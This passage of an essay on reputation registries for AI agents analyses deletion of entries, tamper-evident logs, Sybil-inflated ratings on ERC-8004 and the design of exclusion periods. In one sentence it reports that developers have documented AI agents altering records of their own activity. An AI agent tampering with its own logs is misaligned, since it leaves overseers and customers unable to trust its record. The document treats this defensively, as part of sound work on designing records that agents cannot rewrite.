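The result changes if the seller can try again before every job. With a 30 per cent chance of success each time, it goes without income for only a few rounds before the entry is deleted. Cheating then costs it just 1.7 in later income, so it cheats. It would stay honest only if each attempt had at most a one-in-nine chance of success. Pei found more generally that long-lived agents rarely cooperate when the chance of being able to delete is above some cutoff. A registry that lets agents dispute entries should therefore allow one appeal per entry and make the decision final.

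A high enough fee can also prevent deletion. An agent that can always delete an entry for a fee of *c* earns 5 − *c* by cheating and keeps its record, so a fee of at least 4 removes the incentive to cheat. Pei's *Online Appendix* (2026) to the second paper gives a similar result for markets where some sellers are honest by nature. When deletion costs more than honest work, a sufficiently patient seller never deletes anything and earns nearly as much as it would with a permanent record.

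### Juniors and seniors

Some honesty can survive deletion if both sides are able to cheat and agents stay in the market neither too briefly nor too long. Very short-lived agents don't care about the future, and very long-lived ones run out of reasons to be honest. In between, the outcome depends on *g*, the extra profit from cheating an honest partner, and *l*, the loss from being honest with a cheat. It also depends on whether agents can remove entries or add them. Pei builds one arrangement for each case, dividing agents into "juniors" and "seniors":

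| | Agents can only delete entries | Agents can only add entries |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs required | *g* greater than *l* | *g* less than *l* |
| Juniors | Have no good entry yet | Have no bad entry yet |
| Seniors | Have at least one good entry | Have at least one bad entry |
| Seniors' conduct | Cheat everybody | Cheat everybody |
| Juniors' conduct towards seniors | Honest | Cheat |
| Juniors' conduct towards each other | Honest some of the time | Honest some of the time |
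| Becoming a senior is | A reward | A punishment |

When agents can delete entries, juniors are honest because they want to become seniors, and juniors let seniors cheat them. Juniors have this incentive only while there are enough other juniors to cheat later. If *g* = 4, *l* = 1, and income in the next round is worth 0.99 times as much as income now, before accounting for the risk of leaving the market, Pei's condition holds when careers average 10 or 100 rounds. It fails when they average 1,000, because nearly everyone is a senior and there are few juniors to cheat.

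The payoffs matter because an agent with the best possible record always cheats. Partners can reward it only by treating it better than they treat others, even though it will cheat them. They will do so only if they lose less by being honest with a cheat than with an honest partner, which means that *l* is smaller than *g*. Economists call the two sides' honesty "substitutes" in that case, and "complements" when *l* is larger. Clark and colleagues found the reverse for bare records that nobody can alter, where lasting honesty requires *g* to be less than *l*. A designer who relies on their result has to be sure that agents cannot delete entries, because deletion removes all cooperation under those payoffs. This holds for first-order records and for equilibria that survive small, private differences in what each agent gains. In Milgrom and colleagues' trade, *g* and *l* are equal, and neither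 of Pei's arrangements works.

The argument about continuation values reverses when agents can add entries. An agent that can add whatever it likes could give itself today any record it will have later, so its continuation value never rises. Its only reason to be honest is then to keep that value from falling. If honest jobs sometimes produce bad entries by mistake, the value falls for honest agents too, and after enough falls they have nothing left to lose. Long-lived agents again almost never cooperate. But if the record contains no mistakes, the ability to add entries does no harm in Pei's model, because partners can refuse anybody with a bad entry and ignore the good ones. Deletion ruins even a perfectly accurate record, so a designer who can protect only some entries should protect the bad ones first, although invented entries cause other trouble in practice.

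### How a few opportunists spoil the market

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* tests whether a long record of good work would at least help customers find operators who are honest on principle. In its model, a seller is either honest by nature, so that it always does good work and never deletes anything, or an opportunist that does whatever pays. Customers know how common each type is. They see the entries that remain, but not the seller's age or how many entries it deleted. A customer who distrusts the seller places a small order, on which good work loses money.

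Opportunists in this model do build reputations. They mix good work with cheating while their record grows, and customers trust longer records more. This fits Jeffrey Livingston's finding, cited by Pei, that sales on eBay depend mostly on the number of good reviews. But the reputation is worth almost nothing to a seller that is just starting. When sellers live long enough, an opportunist's expected lifetime income is at most *c*/δ, where *c* is the cost of deleting one entry and δ is the discount factor. With *c* = 1 and the example's δ of 0.9, that is 1.11, compared with 10 for steady honest work under a permanent record. Honest sellers with the same costs can expect no more than opportunists, because an opportunist could earn whatever they earn by copying them. These limits on income apply even if opportunists are rare.

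Deleting entries lets opportunists pass for honest newcomers, whose records are also short. Suppose that nine sellers in ten are honest, that sellers last 1,000 jobs on average, and that every opportunist cheats on every job and deletes the entry. An honest seller has an empty record only before its first job, but an opportunist always has one. Fewer than 1 in 100 sellers with an empty record are then honest. If sellers lasted only ten jobs on average, 47 in 100 would be.

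But if a single good entry proved honesty, opportunists would do one good job to get it, so customers would demand longer records. Pei shows that the required length grows with sellers' lifespans, until it exceeds what opportunists are willing to build. The market settles only when some opportunists cheat at the start and leave the bad entry on their record, and they do that only if hiding it would gain them almost nothing.

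Customers as a group lose little, since honest sellers eventually stand out. The losses fall on honest sellers and their early customers, who place small orders even though the work would have been good. In the first version of *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), Pei also asked whether sellers could avoid this problem by promising to publish only part of their history, so that newcomers would look less suspicious. For a long-lived seller, this is no better than publishing nothing, so it helps only where honest sellers are common enough for customers to trust strangers anyway.

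These results apply to a seller that is impatient relative to its lifespan. Pei finds that a fully patient seller can benefit from a good reputation if honest sellers are common enough, but not if they are rare.

### Making deletions visible

All of these arguments depend on an agent being able to look exactly as it did before the job. In the 2024 draft of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei identifies two kinds of information that would prevent this, the number of dealings that left no entry and the exact date of each entry. Customers could then penalise an agent for a gap, so its continuation value could fall again. Pei suggests that showing only reviews from the last six months would help for the same reason, but showing only the last few reviews would not, since an agent could preserve those by deleting new ones. He shows only that his proof that honesty collapses no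 longer applies once gaps are visible, not that honesty returns.

In the seller example, a public count of dealings can restore honesty completely. If customers who see "41 jobs, 40 entries" treat the gap as a bad entry, an agent gains nothing by deleting one, and cheating again loses it 9. But honest jobs also leave gaps when customers don't report them. If 5 per cent of honest jobs go unreported and a single gap ends an agent's career, an honest agent can expect a total of 6.9, still more than the 5 it would get by cheating. The two totals are equal when one honest job in nine goes unreported. Above that rate, the rule leads otherwise honest agents to cheat, because they expect to lose their customers soon whatever they do.

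Customers could instead compare the number of gaps in an agent's record with the usual number. If one honest job in five goes unreported, an honest agent with 100 jobs will have about 20 gaps and only very rarely more than 32. But a rule that allows 32 gaps also lets an agent cheat about a dozen customers in every hundred and hide it.

It is better to label missing reports and withdrawn reports differently. Each numbered job can be marked as reported, not reported by the deadline, or reported and later withdrawn. Customers can then forgive a missing report but distrust a withdrawn one. An agent would gain nothing by having a report withdrawn, although it would still gain by making sure that nobody writes one.

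Numbering works only if someone other than the agent numbers the jobs. An agent that cheats on job 41 could drop the entry and give the next job the same number, and the two customers would notice only if they compared receipts. Whoever holds the customer's payment should keep the count and raise it when the customer pays, before anyone knows how the job will end. ERC-8004 has no such count, and customers don't have to leave a rating, so a reader cannot tell an agent with 40 satisfied customers from one with 40 satisfied customers and 400 who left no rating.

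### Logs that agents cannot rewrite

Developers have documented AI agents altering records of their own activity, so a registry should not let an agent store or write to the only copy of its record. Several standard techniques can make secret changes detectable, all using a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file produces an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

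A hash chain links entries in order. The registry computes the fingerprint of entry 1, adds it to the text of entry 2, and computes the fingerprint of the two together. It then adds that fingerprint to entry 3, and so on. Each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, so removing entry 2 changes every later fingerprint. But if the agent keeps the chain, it can delete an entry and recompute everything after it, and nobody will notice unless somebody saved one of the old fingerprints. The agent can also remove the newest entry, as in the eleven-jobs argument, without recomputing anything, because a chain without its last link is still a valid chain.

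Checking a long chain also means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, the registry combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2, and those of 3 and 4, then combines the two results into a single "root". To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the registry supplies the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprint of 1 and 2. The reader combines these with the fingerprint of entry 3 and checks that the result matches the published root. With a million entries, a proof needs only 20 fingerprints. With a similarly short proof, the registry can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. A log that offers such proofs is append-only in the sense that nobody can remove an entry without failing a check. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

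The log's operator could still cheat by showing one version to customers and another to everyone else, perhaps because an agent paid it to. Outside witnesses prevent this. Whenever the operator publishes a new root, each witness checks that the new tree extends the last one it saw, then signs the root together with the time. Customers accept only a recent root signed by, say, three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so the operator cannot get two conflicting versions accepted unless a witness dishonestly signs both.

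These proofs show that an entry is in the log, but not that the customer has seen all the entries about an agent. If the agent supplies the entries, it can choose 40 good ones, each with a valid proof, and leave out the rest. In Pei's 2024 draft, cooperation also collapses when agents cannot delete anything but can choose what to disclose. Customers therefore have to get the list of entries from the log, along with the agent's total number of jobs, which the witnesses should also check.

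With these parts, a job could go through the log as follows:

1. The customer deposits the payment and both sides sign the terms. The payment service opens job 41 in the log.
2. The agent delivers.
3. Each side submits a signed account of what happened, and the log publishes neither until it has both or the deadline passes.
4. If the customer submits nothing, the log closes the job as "not reported".
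5. Anyone with the right to correct an entry adds a new one that refers to it, and the original stays.

Some entries in a permanent log are defamatory or contain personal data, and a court may order their removal. To allow for this, the log can store only a fingerprint of each entry, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the text from it, and the text can be kept elsewhere. Somebody other than the agent can then remove the text, while the job number and the words "removed by order" remain.

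An agent can keep a job out of both the log's count and its entries by giving the customer a discount to deal privately. The log also doesn't stop customers from ignoring it, or an operator from restarting under a new identity.

### Buying the customer's silence

An agent that cannot delete an entry can still try to influence the person who writes it. Pei collects evidence of this from human markets. News outlets have reported that Amazon sellers in the United States and Britain paid customers to delete bad reviews, and that firms sued customers for criticising them on Yelp. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found that sellers' retaliation made it riskier for buyers to leave negative reviews than positive ones.

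Negative feedback on eBay is correspondingly rare. Pei, citing Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, reports that 99.3 per cent of reviews were positive and 0.07 per cent were negative. Both figures can be right only if most of the remaining reviews were neutral, so the exact negative rate is uncertain, but it is below 1 per cent. Many more buyers complained to customer service. This gap could weaken deterrence. Suppose that every buyer left a review and 5 per cent had been cheated. Even if 0.7 per cent of the reviews were negative, only 14 per cent of the cheating would have reached the record, far below the 44 per cent that keeps the seller in the example honest.

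The seller can buy a customer's silence cheaply because the customer has already lost the money and gains nothing by warning others. The seller would pay up to 9 to avoid a bad entry, but the customer may settle for a refund of 1. The seller then keeps 4 from the job instead of the 1 it would have earned honestly, and its record stays clean. Cheating stops being profitable only if silence costs at least 4.

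Compensation is not harmful in itself. Under the law merchant's rules, a merchant could also keep a clean record by paying damages, but the judge set the amount. A registry can likewise let agents clear an entry only through a settlement that a third party has approved and that is at least as large as the minimum stake. Private refunds should not change the entry.

A registry can also make it harder for sellers to pay customers not to report bad work. If customers cannot withdraw a report, sellers have no reason to pay them once they have filed it. AI customers can file a report after every job with almost no effort, so inconvenience would no longer explain missing reports, but their operators can still instruct them to accept refunds in return for silence. To prevent that, a marketplace could take a deposit of 4 from each customer and return it once the customer files a report, favourable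 or not. The seller would then have to pay more than 4 for silence, and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. But a customer can recover the deposit and keep the bribe by falsely reporting that the work was good.

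## Keeping false entries out

A log that nobody can alter keeps false entries as well as true ones. The witnesses in the previous section can confirm that entry 41 has not changed, but not that the customer it names exists.

Suppose, in the seller example, that customers hire only agents with a good record, and the seller can fabricate a convincing one for a price F. Each round, it can cheat a customer, drop the identity and fabricate another record, which earns it 5 − F. Honest work earns 1 a round, so F has to be at least 4 for cheating to earn no more than honest work. At a price of 3, cheating earns 2 a round, or 20 in total, compared with 10 for honest work. The price can be lower if customers recognise some of the fakes. If they recognise three in four, the seller needs four attempts on average for each success, so a price of 1 per attempt is enough.

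Customers could also ignore good entries and look only for bad ones, as in Pei's model of agents that can add entries. But a new identity has no bad entries, so a cheat could take one and start again without penalty. Customers need credible good entries to tell an established seller from a returning cheat.

### Why a formula cannot find the fakes

In 2002, John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. He showed that the attack is practically always possible on an open network with no central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic conditions, such as everybody having similar computing power and proving it at the same moment.

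Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric, non-trivial reputation function resists Sybil attacks. A reputation function turns a web of ratings into a score for each account. It is symmetric if it treats all reviewers alike, so that scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the accounts' names. It is non-trivial if it does not give every account the same score.

Suppose a market has 100 accounts, including an excellent seller and a known cheat. The cheat creates 100 fake accounts and has them rate each other exactly as the real ones have. A symmetric function scores accounts using only the pattern of ratings, so it gives the fake copy of the excellent seller the same score as the original, and the cheat trades under the copy's name. Simple averages and counts of good reviews are symmetric, and so is the basic version of PageRank, Google's original formula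 for ranking web pages.

The solution is to trust some reviewers more than others. A customer can start from accounts it already trusts, such as past partners, and count only reviewers whom those accounts trust, directly or through others. Reviews from a web of fake accounts are then ignored, because no trusted account has rated anyone in it. Cheng and Friedman showed that some functions of this kind stop fake accounts from raising a score. One gives each link a limited capacity and scores a seller by how much trust can flow to it from the customer. Adding accounts behind a link doesn't increase how much trust can pass through it. This approach has two disadvantages: customers may see different scores for the same seller, and a good agent has no score until somebody in the trusted network has dealt with it.

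### What the ratings on ERC-8004 contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured what happens when anybody can add ratings for almost nothing. They collected the registrations and ratings on three blockchains that host ERC-8004 (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from its launch to 13 May 2026. These are the figures in their October revision:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
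|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
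| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Reviewers usually need some of a blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send each new account its first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's funding back to that first sender, then to whoever first funded the sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, even on different chains.

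This method shows that accounts got money from the same source, but not that they have the same owner. A platform that gives new users their first coins would make strangers look like one group. Xiong and colleagues exclude senders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay customers from ordinary accounts. The researchers report no error rate for the flag.

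Other evidence also suggests that many of the ratings are fake. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Most gave a score of 70, and 6,295 of them appeared within 24 hours. On Base, 41 per cent of the rated agents had no registration file, so it is unclear what their reviewers had tried. The flag can also miss fakes. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of these accounts then became inactive.

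The ratings that came with proof of payment are harder to interpret. The method flagged 92.6 per cent of the 770 on Base, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof is little evidence of whether a rating is genuine, because the registry does not verify it. But they also traced 669 of these proofs to real payments, nearly all into the escrow account of one platform, which holds customers' money until a job is done. At least 612 of the flagged ratings therefore correspond to real payments. Either operators were hiring their own agents, or the method flagged genuine customers who had got their first coins from the same place. The percentages in the table are best read as shares of reviewers with a common funder, many of whom are probably fake.

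The suspicious ratings also did not always raise agents' scores. On Ethereum, where they fell most heavily on agents that listed a service, removing them lowered the typical score by 11 points among agents that still had other ratings. Removing them raised the typical score by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Some of these ratings may have served only to make agents look busy.

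### What one rating can do

ERC-8004's own summary function returns a plain average, which a single rating can move anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

moves the average to any target τ. The registry accepts numbers up to 1 followed by 38 zeros. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it to zero.

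Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 rules out such absurd numbers, but then an operator can simply add more of them. The number of perfect scores needed to reach τ is

k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ).

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten fake ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that one or two fakes are enough, and between 68 and 88 per cent, depending on the chain, need no more than five. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, which forces an attacker to outnumber the honest reviewers. Outnumbering ten honest reviewers takes eleven fakes, which cost 3 cents on Base. They also recommend limiting how much each reviewer counts, since one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Their other recommendation is to fix a scale for each kind of rating, because some reviewers now use the rating field for an agent's revenue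 in dollars, which can make the average meaningless even when every entry is honest.

These prices are far too low for the seller example. If an honest job earns a dollar, a fabricated record has to cost at least $4, and $4 buys about 1,480 ratings on Base. Customers would have to ignore every agent with fewer ratings than that, and hardly any agent in the study had that many.

### Who may leave a rating

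The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had the agent authorise each client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task, and the agent could not revoke this permission later. In the forum thread on the standard, also titled *ERC-8004*, one of its developers explained that agents would otherwise revoke permission after every negative rating. A later draft turned the permission into a signed message with an expiry date and a limit on the number of ratings.

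An agent can still use this rule to block criticism, by refusing to sign for a customer it intends to cheat or by choosing an expiry date that passes before the customer discovers the fault. A careful customer would insist on a valid permission before paying, but many customers would not. The rule also doesn't prevent false praise, since an operator can sign as many permissions as it likes for its own fake customers. According to Ethereum's later draft, permission reduced spam only partly.

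The January 2026 version dropped the requirement. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, which follows that version, accepts ratings without permission and leaves spam filtering to readers. Xiong and colleagues confirm that the contracts in use also accept ratings without permission, and that an owner can get round the ban on rating its own agent by opening another account. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread had asked for the change, arguing that requiring permission inhibited feedback without stopping Sybils. That may be why the authors dropped the requirement, although the participant was not speaking for them.

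The open rule protects cheated customers, who can now always report. It also lets a rival post a false accusation for less than a cent, which the old rule would have prevented unless the agent had accepted the rival as a client. A third rule would avoid the main problems of both. The payment service that opens each job in the log could issue the permission to report as soon as the customer pays. The agent could then neither withhold permission nor create it without a payment.

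| | Agent gives permission | Anyone may rate | Payment gives permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheated customer | Can be shut out | Can report | Can report |
| A rival's false accusation | Needs the agent's consent | Almost free | Costs the price of a job |
| An operator's false praise | Almost free | Almost free | Costs the fee on a payment to itself |

### What proof of payment costs

Proof of payment makes false praise more expensive, but by less than it seems, because an operator that hires its own agent gets most of the money back. In the seller example, a job sells for 5, the amount the agent keeps if it does no work. With a marketplace fee of 5 per cent, each fake job costs 0.25. Sixteen fake jobs cost 4, so customers should not treat a record as good until it shows at least 16 paid jobs at full price.

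Honest sellers also pay the 0.25 fee, which takes a quarter of their profit on every job, and a newcomer has to find 16 customers willing to hire it without a good record. With a 20 per cent fee, four paid jobs would be enough, but honest work priced at 5 would then earn nothing. A moderate fee with a longer record is usually better.

The proof also has to identify the job. Payments into the escrow account on Base carry no job number, and the address that finally receives the money may differ from the one the agent registered. So an outsider can confirm that somebody paid, but not that this reviewer paid this agent. A usable receipt would name the customer, the agent and the job, and the payment service would sign it.

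Payment is weaker protection against false accusations. A rival that would gain more than 5 from the seller's ruin can buy one job and file a false complaint. Before a single entry can end an agent's career, a third party has to examine the evidence.

### Choosing and backing reviewers

ERC-8004 already lets people reading its reviews trust some reviewers more than others. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a version of the standard's contracts, the summary function works only if the reader supplies a list of reviewers. A selective list provides the asymmetry that Cheng and Friedman's theorem calls for, but a list of every reviewer gives the reader the average that is vulnerable to false reviews.

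Few readers can draw up such a list themselves. They could follow chains of trust between agents, but *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that agents on Ethereum rarely rate each other and that the network of ratings is sparse, so readers would rarely find a usable chain. Specialist services could judge reviewers for them instead. RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026) reports that Davide Crapis, who co-wrote the standard, expects independent monitors to look for fake reviews. But if one monitor's approval is enough to win customers, cheats have a reason to buy it. In the seller example, a cheat would pay up to 4 for it each time.

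Reviewers could instead put down a deposit that they lose if the agent they recommend cheats. Another proposal in the forum thread would let established agents endorse new ones on these terms. As with an agent's own stake, a deposit of 4 is enough if all cheating is detected, whoever the reviewer is. An operator that recommends its own agent through a fake account still loses the deposit if the agent cheats. The same deposit must not back several agents at once, because ten agents backed by a single deposit of 4 could all cheat together and gain 40.

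Deposits suit people who know an agent well, such as a firm that has used it for months. An ordinary customer has little reason to risk a deposit of 4 to help strangers, so the agent would have to pay for recommendations. New agents would pay the most, because nobody knows them yet.

### Checking the work itself

Having an independent validator repeat the job avoids relying on customers' opinions, but it is expensive. In the seller example, honest work costs the agent 4, and repeating it would cost a validator about the same. If customers cannot judge the work themselves, validators have to check 44 per cent of jobs for the record to deter cheating. This costs 1.78 per job, which is more than the agent's profit. Checking one job in ten costs only 0.4 per job, but it deters cheating only if the agent has 40 to lose. Its future income accounts for 9 of that, so it would need a stake of 31.

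A cheaper method is to settle only disputed results. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread describes a system called AgentChain that works as follows:

1. The agent locks up a deposit and publishes its result.
2. For at least 24 hours, anybody can dispute the result by putting up a deposit too.
3. The two sides divide the computation into parts and find the first part on which they disagree, then divide that part again. For a computation of four billion steps, 11 rounds are enough to isolate a single step.
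4. A contract checks that step, and whoever was wrong loses the deposit.

Someone still has to repeat the work to notice an error, and needs a reward for doing so. The method also requires a computation that gives the same result every time. An agent's research report or website will often differ between runs even when both versions are good, so a validator has to use judgement, and someone can pay the validator for a favourable verdict.

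ERC-8004's Validation Registry lets the agent choose who validates its work, so the agent can name a validator run by its own operator to get a good result. The customer or the marketplace should choose the validator instead, preferably at random from a list of validators with deposits of their own.

### Paying for truthful reports

A marketplace can give customers a reason to report truthfully even when nobody can verify the work. In 2003 Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proposed paying for a report only if it matches the next customer's report on the same agent. Suppose half of all agents are reliable and do good work 90 per cent of the time, while the other half do good work 20 per cent of the time. A customer who receives bad work then has reason to think the agent is unreliable, and can expect a 72 per cent chance that the next customer will report bad work. An honest report therefore earns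 the payment 72 per cent of the time, and a false one 28 per cent. After good work, the figures are 77 and 23 per cent.

The payment has to outweigh whatever the customer could earn by lying. If the seller offers 1 for a good review of bad work, an honest report must earn the customer at least 1 more than a false one, so the payment has to be at least 1/(0.72 − 0.28), or about 2.25. Reports match three-quarters of the time, so the marketplace would spend about 1.7 per job, again more than the seller's profit. Jurca and Faltings later worked out how to minimize such payments.

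Collusion is a more serious weakness. If all customers agree to report good work even when the work is bad, their reports always match and they earn more than they would by reporting honestly. Jurca and Faltings designed payments that resist some collusion by comparing each report with several others, but this requires enough honest reports. An operator that controls all of an agent's reviewers supplies every report and collects the payments. Payments for truthful reports are therefore worth considering only as protection against bribery and carelessness, and only when each reporter has to buy a job.

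### Limiting what a false record can win

A marketplace can also accept that some false records will get through and limit how much money customers risk on them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives each agent a limited amount of trust, measured in money, in particular other agents. A customer may pay a seller only if one or more paths of these trust links connect them with enough unused capacity for the whole amount. The payment reserves that capacity while the job is under way. A positive or neutral report releases it for later payments, and a negative report removes it permanently.

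Creating fake identities does not let a cheat take more from honest agents. Suppose honest agents have two links, each with a capacity of 10, to accounts that a cheat controls. The cheat can create 10,000 more accounts and declare that they trust each other with 1,000 each, but every payment from an honest customer still has to pass through one of the two links, so honest agents can lose at most 20. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit that the links set.

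In the seller example, a low enough limit also deters cheating. If honest agents extend no more than 10 in total to all the identities one operator controls, the operator can take at most 10 by cheating, which is what a lifetime of honest work is worth to it. The limit doesn't hold back honest work, since each satisfied customer frees up capacity for the next job.

Attackers could try to use up honest agents' capacity by buying services and then complaining about them. Zhang and colleagues prevent most of this by capping an attacker's payments into the honest network at the amount it has already paid honest sellers for work it reported as good. They also limit the length of each path. If paths can have at most five links, an attacker that has paid honest sellers 10 units can destroy at most 40 units of the capacity between honest agents.

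AgentValve's main drawback is that it relies on a set of starting accounts that everybody assumes to be honest, and whoever chooses them decides which agents can do business at first. Each ordinary payment also costs between $0.04 and $0.21 to authorise. That is a lot in a market where, by Xiong and colleagues' count, the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received 70 cents in total.

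A new seller can buy its first link from one of the starting accounts for a fee, and an operator with several identities could do so repeatedly. If a link lets an agent take one payment of 5, cheating through a newly bought link each time is worthwhile unless the fee is at least 4. Honest newcomers have to pay the same fee, but only once.

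## Deciding how long entries last

The harm that a false entry does to an honest agent depends mostly on how long the entry lasts. Limiting what a cheat can steal does not reduce this harm. A designer can keep every entry forever or let entries expire under a fixed rule. The agent cannot influence that rule, so expiry differs from erasure, where the agent decides whether to remove an entry. Pei's argument about deletion does not apply to expiry, because an agent loses income while it waits for an entry to expire.

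### What a permanent record achieves

In the seller example, a seller that cheats loses 9 if the entry is permanent. If customers refuse it for only seven rounds, it loses 4.70, which is still more than the 4 it gains. But the seven-round exclusion deters the seller only if 85 per cent of cheating reaches the record, compared with 44 per cent for a permanent entry.

Keeping entries permanently may also help customers predict what an agent will do, and it means nobody has to judge when an offence is old enough to forget. Public blockchains do this by default. The arguments against permanence concern accidents, how customers use old entries, and the position of agents that have no entries yet.

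### Accidents

Suppose that 2 per cent of honest jobs are recorded as cheating, because a customer misread the terms, a checker made a mistake or the agent broke its contract by accident. If one entry excludes an agent permanently, the chance that an honest agent is still in business after *n* jobs is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below half at the 35th job, which an agent doing a job a minute reaches in 35 minutes. The rule still deters cheating, since an honest agent can expect 8.47 in total and a cheat only 5, but it eventually excludes most of the agents that stay honest.

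Temporary exclusion avoids this. Let T be the number of rounds for which customers refuse an agent after a bad entry, and V the total that an honest agent with a clean record can expect. Then

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.98 × V + 0.02 × 0.9ᵀ × V).

A cheat certainly gets an entry, and an honest agent gets one 2 per cent of the time, so cheating raises the risk by 98 points. Honesty pays if

0.98 × 0.9 × V × (1 − 0.9ᵀ) ≥ 4.

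The left side is 3.81 for six rounds and 4.21 for seven. A six-round wait deterred restarts when the record contained no mistakes, but it is now one round too short. With seven rounds, an honest agent does 50 jobs on average before a false entry and then misses seven, so it works about 88 per cent of the time. Its expected total rises to 9.14.

The exclusion has to be longer if some cheating never reaches the record:

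| Share of cheating recorded | Shortest exclusion that deters it | Time an honest agent spends working |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 rounds | 88% |
| 80% | 10 rounds | 83% |
| 60% | 21 rounds | 70% |
| 50% | None, even permanent exclusion fails | – |

The last row shows that mistakes also raise the share of cheating that must be on record for permanent exclusion to work. The share rises from 44 to 54 per cent because an honest agent's future is worth less and honesty no longer guarantees a clean record.

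Permanent exclusion would still remove many honest agents even if the designer corrected most mistakes. Appeals would help, and so would the law merchant's rule on damages, but if appeals remove three-quarters of the false entries, half of all honest agents are still excluded after 139 jobs. Better checking only delays the problem for an agent that does thousands of jobs. Permanent exclusion can also discourage true reports, since a customer that hopes to use an agent again has a reason not to end its career over one bad job. For an agent that has broken a contract once, perhaps by accident, temporary exclusion is the better answer to Hadfield and Koh's question about blacklisting.

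### Why a known end date can undo the penalty

Temporary exclusion works only if customers refuse the agent until its time is up. Hadfield and Koh suggest that limited records might sustain cooperation more robustly than long ones, and cite two papers. One, by Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin (1989), concerns games of common interest, in which a single outcome is best for both players, so it doesn't cover a seller that can gain 4 at a customer's expense.

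The second paper, *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013), supports the opposite conclusion. It studies games in which players move in turn and society remembers only a limited stretch of the past. When each player's payoffs differ slightly in ways that others cannot see, the only equilibria that survive are those in which players ignore any past event that does not affect present payoffs. Cheating an earlier customer is such an event, so players don't punish it.

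Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, found the same weakness in large markets where strangers decide whether to trust each other. In the seller example it works like this:

1. An agent is in the last round of a seven-round exclusion. If somebody hires it now and it cheats, it will be out for another seven rounds. It has as much to lose as an agent with a clean record, so it will work honestly.
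2. A customer who can see the date of the entry works this out and hires the agent.
3. The exclusion now lasts six rounds in practice. That costs a cheat 3.81, less than the 4 it gains, so agents with clean records start to cheat too.

A longer exclusion also collapses, but in more steps. Customers hire agents in the last round of their exclusion, then those in the round before it, and so on until the exclusion is too short to deter anyone.

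Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to hide the date of a bad entry. In *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (2017), an earlier version about lending, they explain that lenders then cannot tell which defaulters are close to a clean record. Most of the others are a bad risk. An agent with two or more rounds of exclusion left would miss most of the next few rounds anyway, so it has at most 3.40 to lose by cheating again. If customers see only that an agent has had a bad entry in the last seven rounds, six in seven such agents would cheat them, so customers refuse them all, which keeps the penalty in force.

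Dates are hard to hide from software, however, because a customer that copies the register every round can see when an entry first appeared. A designer can get round this by ending exclusions at random, for example by giving each excluded agent a one-in-nine chance of readmission after every round. An agent that has waited a long time is then no closer to readmission than one that has just been excluded. If somebody hired an excluded agent, it would gain 4 by cheating and lose nothing, because its chance of readmission would stay the same. Customers therefore refuse to hire it, even if they know when its exclusion began. For an agent that isn't excluded, the expected loss from cheating is 4.05, just enough to deter it. Exclusions last nine rounds on average, and honest agents work 85 per cent of the time instead of 88.

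A marketplace that controls who can trade can more simply suspend the agent. On an open network, anyone can still hire an agent that others have excluded.

### What happened when bankruptcies disappeared from credit reports

For decades, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act has generally made credit bureaus drop most bad entries from credit reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. David Musto's *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004) studied borrowers whose bankruptcies had just reached the ten-year limit. Their credit scores rose sharply and banks offered them more credit, but they later defaulted more often than their new scores predicted.

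Musto's first finding suggests that penalties don't always collapse. If lenders had stopped caring about a bankruptcy as its removal approached, removing it would have changed little. They probably still cared because former bankrupts differ from other borrowers. In the seller example, all agents are alike, and an entry affects only what they have to lose. Among AI agents, an entry for cheating may, like a bankruptcy, reveal a difference, in this case how an operator instructs its agents. That gives customers a reason to refuse the agent until the entry expires.

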